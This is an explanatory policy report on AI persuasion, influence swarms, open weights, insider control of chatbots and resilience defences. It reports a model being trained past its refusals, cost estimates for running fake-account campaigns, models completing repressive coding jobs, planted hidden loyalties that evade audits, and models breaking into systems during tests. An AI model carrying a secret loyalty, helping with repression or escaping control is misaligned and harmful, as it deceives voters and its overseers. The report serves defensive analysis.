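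Later work does without the scoring model, but its evidence is weaker. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a copy of Llama 3.1 8B already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still declined to make text more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on persuasive arguments from a dataset that Anthropic had published. 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each text.

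| Text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same model after training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after a further stage that taught it to prefer stronger arguments | 0.185 |

The only other model involved in the training was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, which checked that the text was coherent, and no large model picked the replies. However, GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, which conflicts with most other research and suggests that the study was a poor test of GPT-4. Participants also read fixed texts instead of having a conversation, nobody measured whether the effect lasted, and the team did not register its plan in advance. The study by Dalmiere and colleagues is good evidence that an operator can make a small model more persuasive on their own computer,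 but much weaker evidence that such a model can match the best large ones.

The data also still depends partly on large models, since Anthropic's dataset includes arguments written by its Claude models. But that dataset is already public, and thousands of people may have copied it, so Anthropic can't withdraw it the way a company can close a customer's account.

### How much computing power does a campaign need?

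Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, far less computation than training it. In an election with ten million voters and a one-point margin, about 240,000 open conversations could reverse the result if they worked as well as the one in the basic income experiment. At 10,000 tokens per conversation, enough for 12 drafts of every reply, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all 240,000. A single H100 running at a tenth of its top speed would finish in less than five days, at a cost of about $320 if it rents for $3 an hour. A scoring model would increase the computation and the cost, perhaps several times over if it were large, but the operator would still find it harder to get 240,000 voters to talk.

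Fake accounts avoid part of that difficulty by joining conversations that people are already having. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. The paper contrasts these swarms with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which relied on human workers. One per cent of users saw 70% of that operation's content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Swarms might be more effective because they could test many messages and infiltrate communities over months, but Schroeder and colleagues say the harm would depend on how platforms and governments respond.

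*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, distinguishes swarms from campaigns in which people use AI to manage many accounts. The Russian and Iranian groups that OpenAI banned in October 2026 look like the second, less advanced kind, because their staff asked ChatGPT for articles, comments and reports. Agents at the top of the paper's four-level scale revise their own intermediate goals and divide up the work without being told to. None of the operations OpenAI exposed is known to have reached that level.

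Researchers have shown that such a campaign is technically possible, at least in a simulation. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network in which Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, played both the propagandists and the public. The largest run had 10,000 propagandists and 100,000 simulated citizens. In smaller runs, 1,000 propagandists interacted with about half of 10,000 citizens. Compared with identical runs without propagandists, trust in Russia rose by 0.13 on a ten-point scale and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. The size of these shifts depends on rules the researchers chose, and they stress that the results don't estimate real persuasion. The runs do show that an open-weight model can keep thousands of coordinated accounts running throughout a campaign.

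A real operator would need less computing power than the simulation, which also had to simulate the public. If 10,000 accounts each acted 50 times a day, and the model processed 5,000 tokens per action, a model of this size would need about 18 H100s running continuously.

| Task | Computation (FLOP) | How far below the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Train Llama 3.1 8B from the beginning | 7.5 × 10²³ | 13 times |
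| Run 10,000 fake accounts for a month | 4.7 × 10²¹ | About 2,000 times |
| Hold 240,000 persuasive conversations | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 260,000 times |
| Retrain Llama 3.1 8B on persuasive arguments | 10¹⁸ | About 10 million times |

Cloud identity checks would be unlikely to detect any of the last three. Eighteen H100s are about 2% of the limit in the November 2026 rule, and to a cloud company they would look like any small business's chatbot servers. A limit low enough to include them would also cover a huge number of ordinary customers. The company would also have to inspect what its customers' models were writing, which raises the privacy problems of monitoring political conversations. A government could avoid suspicion by renting through a front company in a country outside the rule, or by buying the chips.

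Identity records would be more useful after someone else discovered a campaign. If a social media platform traced fake accounts to a rented server, the cloud company could tell investigators who paid for it and whether the same customer rented others. The records would have to cover small customers to be useful in this way, while rules meant to prevent catastrophe can reasonably focus on the largest.

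Controls on computing power could matter more if the most effective swarms need the most advanced models. Planning a campaign for months and adapting to a platform's defences is harder than writing a good argument, and ability at long tasks may depend more on computation than persuasiveness does. Export controls might then delay some operators, though probably not for long, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same performance. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that.

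Falling costs also make these controls less effective against catastrophe, because a dangerous capability that only three companies can afford today may be affordable for 30 in a few years. Bernardi and colleagues warn that regulators who kept a fixed limit on capability would eventually have to supervise very small developers, perhaps even individuals. A delay of a few years could still be valuable if governments used it to improve vaccines or the security of power grids. It would do little to protect elections, because persuasive small models are already available.

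### Open weights and the operators who leave

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it without safeguards or monitoring. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models reply to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters, from far left to far right. Three were open-weight, and the fourth was the version of Gemini built into Google's Chrome browser. The models produced 11,520 replies without refusing once, and they became more extreme when answering a counter-argument. One of the four models graded all the replies, including its own. The study measured how well the models stayed in character but not whether they persuaded anyone.

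Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting models and more into detecting coordinated campaigns. He expected covert operators to avoid companies' chatbots because the companies could discover them and cut them off. The groups that OpenAI caught in 2026 took that risk anyway, probably for convenience. But the Chinese status reports that OpenAI found earlier that year described running Chinese models on local computers, so at least one large programme already had an alternative.

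Stricter monitoring is less effective than it looks because influence operations can switch to models they run themselves. For example, a company might catch 30 of the 100 operations using its chatbot. If it improves its monitoring enough to catch half of those that stay, but 50 leave, it will catch only 25. Investigators will also lose access to the kind of internal paperwork that exposed many operations. Nobody knows how many operators would leave.

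Refusals and bans on the leading AI services do more against catastrophic misuse than against influence operations, as long as no open-weight model has the same dangerous knowledge. Someone trying to build a biological weapon loses important help if they have to switch to an open-weight model that knows much less about pathogens than the leading services' best models. A propagandist who switches to a small model may lose only a few points of persuasiveness, or none.

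The case for openness is also strong. Much of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from open-weight models. Hackenburg and colleagues could separate the effect of model size from that of post-training only because they could give models of different sizes the same further training. Companies rarely let outsiders do this with their best systems. Olejnik chose a local model as his grader partly because companies withdraw theirs. For example, OpenAI removed a preview of GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025, so outsiders can't repeat earlier tests on it. Election officials and journalists can also run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending sensitive material to a company.

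Bernardi and colleagues add that open release encourages innovation and competition and spreads decision-making power. This matters for elections because a few dominant developers could gain a great deal of political influence. They also list harms that have already happened, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-made images of child abuse, neither of which required a model anywhere near the training thresholds.

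The US currently has no special export control on model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. That control covered only unpublished weights, so it would not have stopped an open release.

Withholding the next small model would do little to protect elections, because Llama 3.1 8B has been public since July 2024 and nobody can recall it. Withholding a large model that could help someone make a pathogen might prevent a catastrophe, if no comparable model is already public. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need to test it as an attacker would use it, with its refusals removed and after further training on the dangerous subject. The same test could also measure persuasion with little extra work, but a high score would justify blocking the release only if the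 model were much more persuasive than models already public.

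## Who checks the companies and governments that control the models?

Most AI safeguards rely on companies and governments to prevent misuse. Companies filter answers and ban accounts, and governments set thresholds and receive incident reports. But a company can change overnight what its model tells hundreds of millions of people, and a government can press the company to do so. Either could bias a popular chatbot's answers before an election. With much more capable models, a few people inside a company or government might be able to seize power or refuse to give it up.

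### One threat at two scales

An insider with privileged access to a model, and nobody to stop them, can try to sway an election today and could use a more capable model to seize power. They can make a present-day chatbot flatter one candidate or leave out an awkward fact about another. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers systems that surpass human experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking. A few officials with exclusive access to such systems could keep gaining power until they were able to stage a coup. The report adds that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them. Coup plotters have always needed many people to join them or stand aside, and AI of this kind would largely remove that obstacle.

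An election skewed by a biased chatbot could also be the first step towards a seizure of power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and civilian control of the military, cites research showing that democracies now erode more often because sitting leaders expand their powers than because of classic coups. A leader who narrowly won with the chatbot's help could weaken the courts and take control of more powerful AI before the next vote.

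A tilted chatbot would probably decide only very close elections on its own. Suppose half the voters in an election with ten million voters used the same chatbot, and it switched one person in 100, roughly the uncertain estimate from the hidden-persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues. The leading candidate would lose about 25,000 supporters to the other side, enough to overturn a lead of about half a percentage point.

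Voters might not notice a systematic bias in a chatbot. Competitors can publicly challenge a news outlet that publishes something false, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that people talk to chatbots in private and have no common forum for contesting such a bias.

### Few hands or many?

Restricting the most capable models to a few closely supervised organisations would keep them away from many people who want weapons, but it would give those organisations more power over everyone else.

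The case for restriction rests mainly on misuse and loss of control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) predicts that the US government may want more control over private AI development as it recognises these dangers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can compete with humans at every mental task.) Fewer copies of a model also mean fewer chances to steal it. If, hypothetically, each organisation holding a dangerous model had a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 6% with three holders and about 64% with 50.

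*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that a group controlling a superintelligent system could escape all political checks and carry out a "snap coup". Rivals with comparable models could expose the plot or resist it. If more groups had such models, more leaders might be tempted to try a coup, but each would face more opposition. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares dividing control of AI to the way some states divide armed force among several organisations to make a coup harder. It adds that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Five competing suppliers would offer little protection if they all depended on one cloud company.

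The record so far doesn't settle the argument. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that the worst visible risks in 2026 came from the most safety-conscious developers, but only because nobody else yet had models that dangerous. He considers it dishonest to cite the risks from those developers as a reason to spread the models more widely.

One compromise is to let outsiders examine the models without giving them the weights. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting outside scientists study them and criticise the developer's safety case, while still keeping the weights from terrorists. A legislature or court could also use the same models as the executive through a company's servers. This would keep most of the protection against theft, and the people in charge wouldn't be the only ones with expert AI advice.

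### Political steering so far

The clearest cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation. The company started publishing Grok's prompts and promised that no employee could change them without review.

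Two months later, users saw from Grok 4's displayed searches that it was looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A published prompt would not have revealed this behavior.

Developers can also steer a model through training. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 model avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. The US company Perplexity was able to retrain a copy to answer them because DeepSeek had published the weights.

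Nobody has shown that any of this changed a vote. These cases were also easy to spot, so they are poor evidence about how often someone steers a model more carefully.

### Would a model refuse to help?

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. The requests drew on historical authoritarian methods and included mass surveillance, disinformation, hiding safety problems from inspectors and using customer data to find a company's critics. They had six levels of difficulty, from a blunt request to an innocent-looking coding job on software with a plainly repressive purpose. Other language models scored the replies out of 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

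OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. DeepSeek complied every time when the request was spread over several messages. But all five models did almost all of the coding jobs. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Opus 4.6 added logging to software that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of the company.

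The coding result is the most worrying, because an official or executive can divide almost any project into small technical jobs, as the Chinese hackers who misused Claude did in 2025. The test is limited because Hall had not yet compared the automated scores with human ratings, and companies have since released newer models. He also stresses that questioning the public version of a model cannot show what an insider could do by altering it.

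People disagree about whether models should refuse at all. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an ordinary agency or a censor, and the model often can't tell which. If it refuses, a private company has in effect overruled an elected government. After Anthropic drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

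Human officials sometimes refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several South Korean commanders disobeyed orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, which probably prevented something worse. An army of AI systems that obeyed every order would remove that protection. This is a good reason to make models refuse clearly unlawful orders, but it doesn't justify letting them judge every disputed policy.

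### Loyalties that tests miss

A model with a hidden loyalty serves a particular person, party or state but behaves normally most of the time. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with a bias that a company states openly, but not one designed to escape notice.

The first experiments in detecting hidden behaviours are discouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that tests that only queried the model mostly missed a narrow loyalty to one politician, even when the auditors knew which politician to look for. Checking the training data helped. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours that it did not disclose when asked, and had an AI investigator look for them. The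 investigator's success varied greatly between kinds of model. Because researchers planted these behaviours, the experiments show that audits can fail but not how common hidden loyalties are.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because ordinary tests detect it fairly easily. They think current models lack the ability to scheme persistently on someone's behalf, though future ones may gain it. Their ranking makes sense for national security, but before an election, detection also has to be fast. A bias that outsiders take ten days to discover could be present for the whole final week of a campaign.

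### What each check can do

| Check | Before an election | Against a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Published specifications and system prompts | Let outsiders compare a chatbot's answers with its stated rules | Expose open favouritism but not a hidden loyalty |
| Logs and two-person approval | Stop one employee from tilting answers alone | Force a plotter to recruit colleagues and leave a record |
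| Security of model weights | Does little, since a company can tilt its own product | Makes it harder to steal a model or swap in an altered one |
| Outside audits | Can compare how a model treats rival candidates | Can search the model and its training data for hidden loyalties |
| Whistleblower protection | Can bring a warning within days | May give the only warning of a secret project |
| Limits on government use | Keep official chatbots out of campaigning | Keep people who can refuse unlawful orders in the chain of command |

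A model specification sets out the values and principles a developer trains its model to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs, but Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that disclosure rules don't cover most information of this kind. A company could therefore stop publishing its specification, or omit a partisan instruction from the published version.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each new model and that tamper-proof logs record who approved it, what tests it passed and how it should behave. A company can also compute a fingerprint of the approved weights and check regularly that the model answering users still matches it. These measures work well against a rogue employee but are much weaker against a chief executive who can tell the other approvers to say yes, which is why *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends applying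 the same access rules to executives. Security can also concentrate power. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the staff who filter training data into separate teams so that no insider understands the whole system, but they admit that this gives more power to the few people who do understand it.

Auditors can check for both a political tilt and a hidden loyalty by asking a model for the same help on behalf of many politicians and comparing the answers. Access to the ordinary chatbot is enough to detect a political tilt, but the evidence suggests that auditors also need the training data and probably the weights to detect a hidden loyalty. The company shouldn't know the questions in advance, since it could train the model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, although the partners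 published only the method, not a score. It also reports that AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

Whistleblowers matter most when the person in charge is the problem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff may therefore need a way to report problems outside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It might not protect an engineer who reports colleagues for secretly tilting a chatbot towards a candidate, because a tilt doesn't meet the law's threshold of deaths or damage. Legislators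 could close that gap by also protecting reports of concealed political changes to models.

Governments increasingly run their own AI services. On September 29, 2026, Trump unveiled America.gov, which Basu describes as an AI-powered front door to federal services. Such a site could present a benefit or a voting rule in a way that favours the governing party, so it needs published instructions and outside tests as much as a company's chatbot does. Military and intelligence uses are harder to check because, as Forethought explains, government contracts often require companies to keep no data, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to investigate. A law could require agencies to keep tamper-proof logs that a bipartisan legislative committee can read.

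Agencies can also buy AI from several developers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that staff could then use one company's model to check another's work. A plotter would have to compromise several models, but this protection disappears if the same official controls them all.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

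Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have the board committee hold a first compliance review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

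The accord is about safety, and the risks it names, according to Mascellino, are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. It does not name political bias. Companies must also monitor "alignment", which an auditor could reasonably take to include hidden loyalties, because a model that secretly serves one person isn't doing what its developer claims. Ordinary political bias fits less well, because a model that follows a partisan instruction is aligned with the company that gave it.

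Reporting to the board should help against a rogue employee. It would help less against Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace its directors. The four layers also place no limits on the government, although Forethought counts heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies, and the president can fire him at any time.

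### When the checker wants a particular answer

If a government-run audit also tested models for political bias, officials could use it to demand favourable answers. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from four AI companies after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A company that wants to win federal contracts or avoid an investigation may change its models' political answers without being ordered to.

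Secrecy makes this kind of pressure harder to detect. In June 2026 Trump ordered a federal review of advanced models, which Fortune describes as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the review prepares the way for a licensing system and calls it "egregious" that the administration classified the details. It also quotes Dave Kasten, who has the opposite worry, that the government sees too little, since Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before officials knew of it.

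Both concerns are reasonable, and they call for separate checks. Officials need to know which models could help with weapons or escape control, and they have good reason to keep some test results secret. Political tests don't need the same secrecy. Universities, journalists and auditors with different political views could run them, keep the questions from the company until the test is over, and publish every answer.

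The law could require a company to disclose any deliberate instruction or training that favours a party or candidate, without letting officials decide which answers are fair. This rule would have covered the instruction that protected Musk and Trump in February 2025. Companies could still support a candidate openly, as newspapers do.

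## Which defences work whatever model the attacker uses?

Defences such as up-to-date servers, paper ballots and vaccine factories work the same way whichever model the attacker uses. They are part of resilience, the ability of institutions and the public to withstand harmful uses of AI and recover from them. Filters, audits and approval rules protect people only when somebody controls the model and is willing to restrict it. They fail if an attacker runs an open-weight model at home, or if the people in charge of the model are themselves the danger.

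### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Training thresholds and refusals act on the first two steps. What the paper calls adaptation acts on the last three, on the assumption that the capability has already spread.

Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. An arms manufacturer targeted by fake emails meant to steal its secrets, for instance, can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), let very few people open sensitive files (defence), and keep misleading documents among the real ones so that thieves can't rely on what they steal (remedy). The paper applies these categories to three larger risks.

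| Risk | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime; ask social media users to prove they are human | Public awareness campaigns; provenance and detection tools | Open investigations; a new election in extreme cases |
| Cyberterrorism | Cross-border agreements to prosecute; early detection of intruders | AI that finds and fixes software flaws; shared warnings | Backup power, repair drills and compensation |
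| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Human approval, audits and whistleblower protection | Removing harmful AI systems from their roles; shared incident reports |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't claim that any of them works. Some have been tried since 2024. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had unexpectedly won the first round. Officials barred him from the May 2025 rerun. Rerunning a vote is a remedy only if most people trust whoever orders it, and in this case critics called the published evidence thin and many of Georgescu's supporters felt that the court had stolen the election.

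In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, institutions slowly hand more decisions to AI because it seems better or cheaper on average, until nobody can check what it decides. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one limit to this, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The incidents of summer 2026 were much more sudden. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly through basic security lapses, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Better ordinary security would therefore have stopped most of these models, just as it would stop a human intruder.

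### One patch for the clinic and the county

Voter rolls, results websites and election offices run on the same kinds of software as hospitals and power companies. Fixing a flaw in that software protects all of them.

AI has made such fixes more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power.

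The models had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The institute had switched off their safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The test therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use either model to break into a real company. But it shows how much a company would depend on its own network defences if a model this capable escaped its developer's control or became available without safeguards.

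The emergency over PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, showed what good defence looks like. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws, both more than a decade old, that could let a stranger run their own code on a server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, helped by AI, proved that the bugs were exploitable.

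The researchers told the foundation about the flaws privately, and over several months the largest web hosts received fixes before the public release on October 21. The flaws mostly stayed secret, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before the fixes came out. The expected wave of mass break-ins didn't happen. Whittaker credits the early fixes and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and warns that many sites are still exposed.

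Installing security fixes quickly can greatly reduce the risk of a break-in. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each day of breaking into any server that lacks a fix, whether it belongs to a hospital or a voter registration office. An organisation that takes 30 days to install the fix has a 45% chance of a break-in (1 − 0.98³⁰), compared with 2% for one that takes a day. If AI raises the attackers' daily chance to 10%, the slow organisation's risk rises to 96% and the fast one's to 10%.

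Evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports this emphasis on speed. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September but exploited no new weaknesses. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

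Defenders can use AI too. In the August 2025 final of a US government contest for automated security tools, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Linux project was fixing more than a thousand flaws in a month. Election groups have begun to benefit. *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* (McLaughlin, October 2026) reports that security experts used AI to uncover a flaw in the logistics software of an independent agency that provides election information.

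AI developers can extend this advantage by giving defenders a new model before they release it to everyone. Bernardi and colleagues hope that the best models will then find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI currently favours attackers, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Defenders have to be careful because a bad fix can shut down a hospital's computers, while attackers don't care what breaks. Fixes can also be slow to arrive after a flaw is found. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had delayed one of PHP's fixes for months.

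Early access also tends to go to large companies. That makes sense for PHP, because one host can protect thousands of customers, including any small election office that rents space from it. An office or clinic that runs its own server has to install the fix itself. Governments could pay for a shared team to install fixes for election offices and clinics, and the case for such a team has grown since federal agencies cut their help to American election offices.

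Attackers targeted election-related systems before and during the 2026 midterms. A week before the vote, the Federal Election Commission, which publishes campaign finances, took its filing system offline after reported hacking attempts. *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt* (Silverman, 2026) notes that the commission doesn't run polling places or count ballots. But political groups couldn't file reports showing who was paying for last-minute campaigning, so voters temporarily lost that information. On Election Day, a state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five surges in traffic to its ballot drop box locator, according to *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Neither report linked the attacks to AI.

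Secure servers still do nothing about fake videos, which need no break-in.

### Paper ballots and audits

If an attacker gets into the counting equipment, paper ballots let officials recover the true result. Nearly all American voters now use paper ballots or machines that print a paper record. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it.

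Suppose the machines report that a candidate won by 50.5% to 49.5% in an election with ten million voters. If she didn't win, the machines must have recorded at least 50,000 ballots wrongly, or one in 200. A random sample of 600 ballots would have about a 5% chance of missing them all (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If officials find errors, they check more ballots, and if necessary they count every ballot by hand. The sample size depends on the margin and hardly at all on the number of voters, so 600 ballots would also be enough for a country ten times as large. With a margin of a tenth of a percentage point, officials would need about 6,000.

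Colorado ran the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017. Georgia's presidential race in 2020 was so close that officials counted all five million or so ballots by hand. They found a few thousand that counties had missed and confirmed that Biden had won.

The method fails if the paper is wrong. In 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan held a mock election in which machines printed ballots with one vote changed. Only 40% of the 241 participants looked over their printed ballot, and only 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. Marking ballots by hand avoids this problem. Audits also can't undo persuasion or suppression, because a ballot doesn't show why someone voted as they did or who stayed at home. They don't convince everyone either, and many of Donald Trump's supporters went on believing that he had won Georgia.

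### Correcting lies and warning voters

Researchers have tested both corrections and advance warnings, sometimes with conflicting results. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, with fact-checks before, during or after each one. A week later, fact-checks shown after the headline had reduced mistakes about which headlines were true by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for those shown during and 5.7% for those shown before. This favours quick official correction even after a lie has begun to spread, as with the ballot-tearing video in Bucks County.

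A warning may work better if it teaches people about a manipulator's tactics or explains how elections are protected than if it rebuts a single headline. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short video ads on YouTube about common tactics, such as false dilemmas and emotional language. Viewers who answered a test question within a day recognised the tactics about 5% better than people who hadn't seen the videos. John Carey and colleagues (2025) tested messages about election fraud in the United States and Brazil. Advance explanations of how officials secure the vote increased trust in elections, and so did corrections from sources with no partisan reason to defend the result.

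A 5% improvement is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. A more serious concern is that these lessons may make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with games that teach people to spot misinformation, and found that players mostly became more likely to call any news false, including true news. That would help a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. None of these experiments measured votes. A warning about deceptive tactics also offers little protection against a hidden campaign that uses true arguments.

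Local newspapers can check a rumour about a polling place faster than a national outlet can, and readers may trust them more. But the United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005. Joshua Darr and colleagues (2018) found that after a local paper closed, split-ticket voting fell by about 1.9%, which suggests that people relied more on party labels. Nobody has shown that funding local news makes voters harder to manipulate, so the case for it as a safeguard is plausible but indirect.

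These measures might also help a little in a catastrophe, since people who trust official corrections are more likely to follow advice during an epidemic.

### DNA screening and vaccines

Some defences, such as screening DNA orders, do a great deal against engineered pandemics but almost nothing for elections. Companies that manufacture DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, and it applies equally to customers who got help from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

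Screening software needs fixes too. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that the software could miss some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Before publishing, the researchers warned the suppliers confidentially, much as PHP's researchers did. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

Independent layers can reduce the risk sharply even if each is imperfect. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts still leaves a 63% chance that at least one of 100 people seeking a weapon gets through. If screening then stops 90% of those who pass the filter, the chance falls to about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). This figure holds only if people who fool the filter are no better than others at getting past the screening.

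Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks limit the damage if prevention fails. The first Covid-19 vaccine authorised after full trials took nearly 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut that to 100 days. Researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere estimated that meeting this target for Covid-19, with no other changes, would have saved about 8.3 million lives by the end of 2021. These defences also help against natural diseases, so people who doubt that AI will ever help make a weapon can still support investing in them.

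### How far can a society rely on recovery?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of protection against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so training models to behave well and keeping them from dangerous people can't be enough. They also think the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI is. That would give institutions time to adapt, though they believe those institutions need serious reform.

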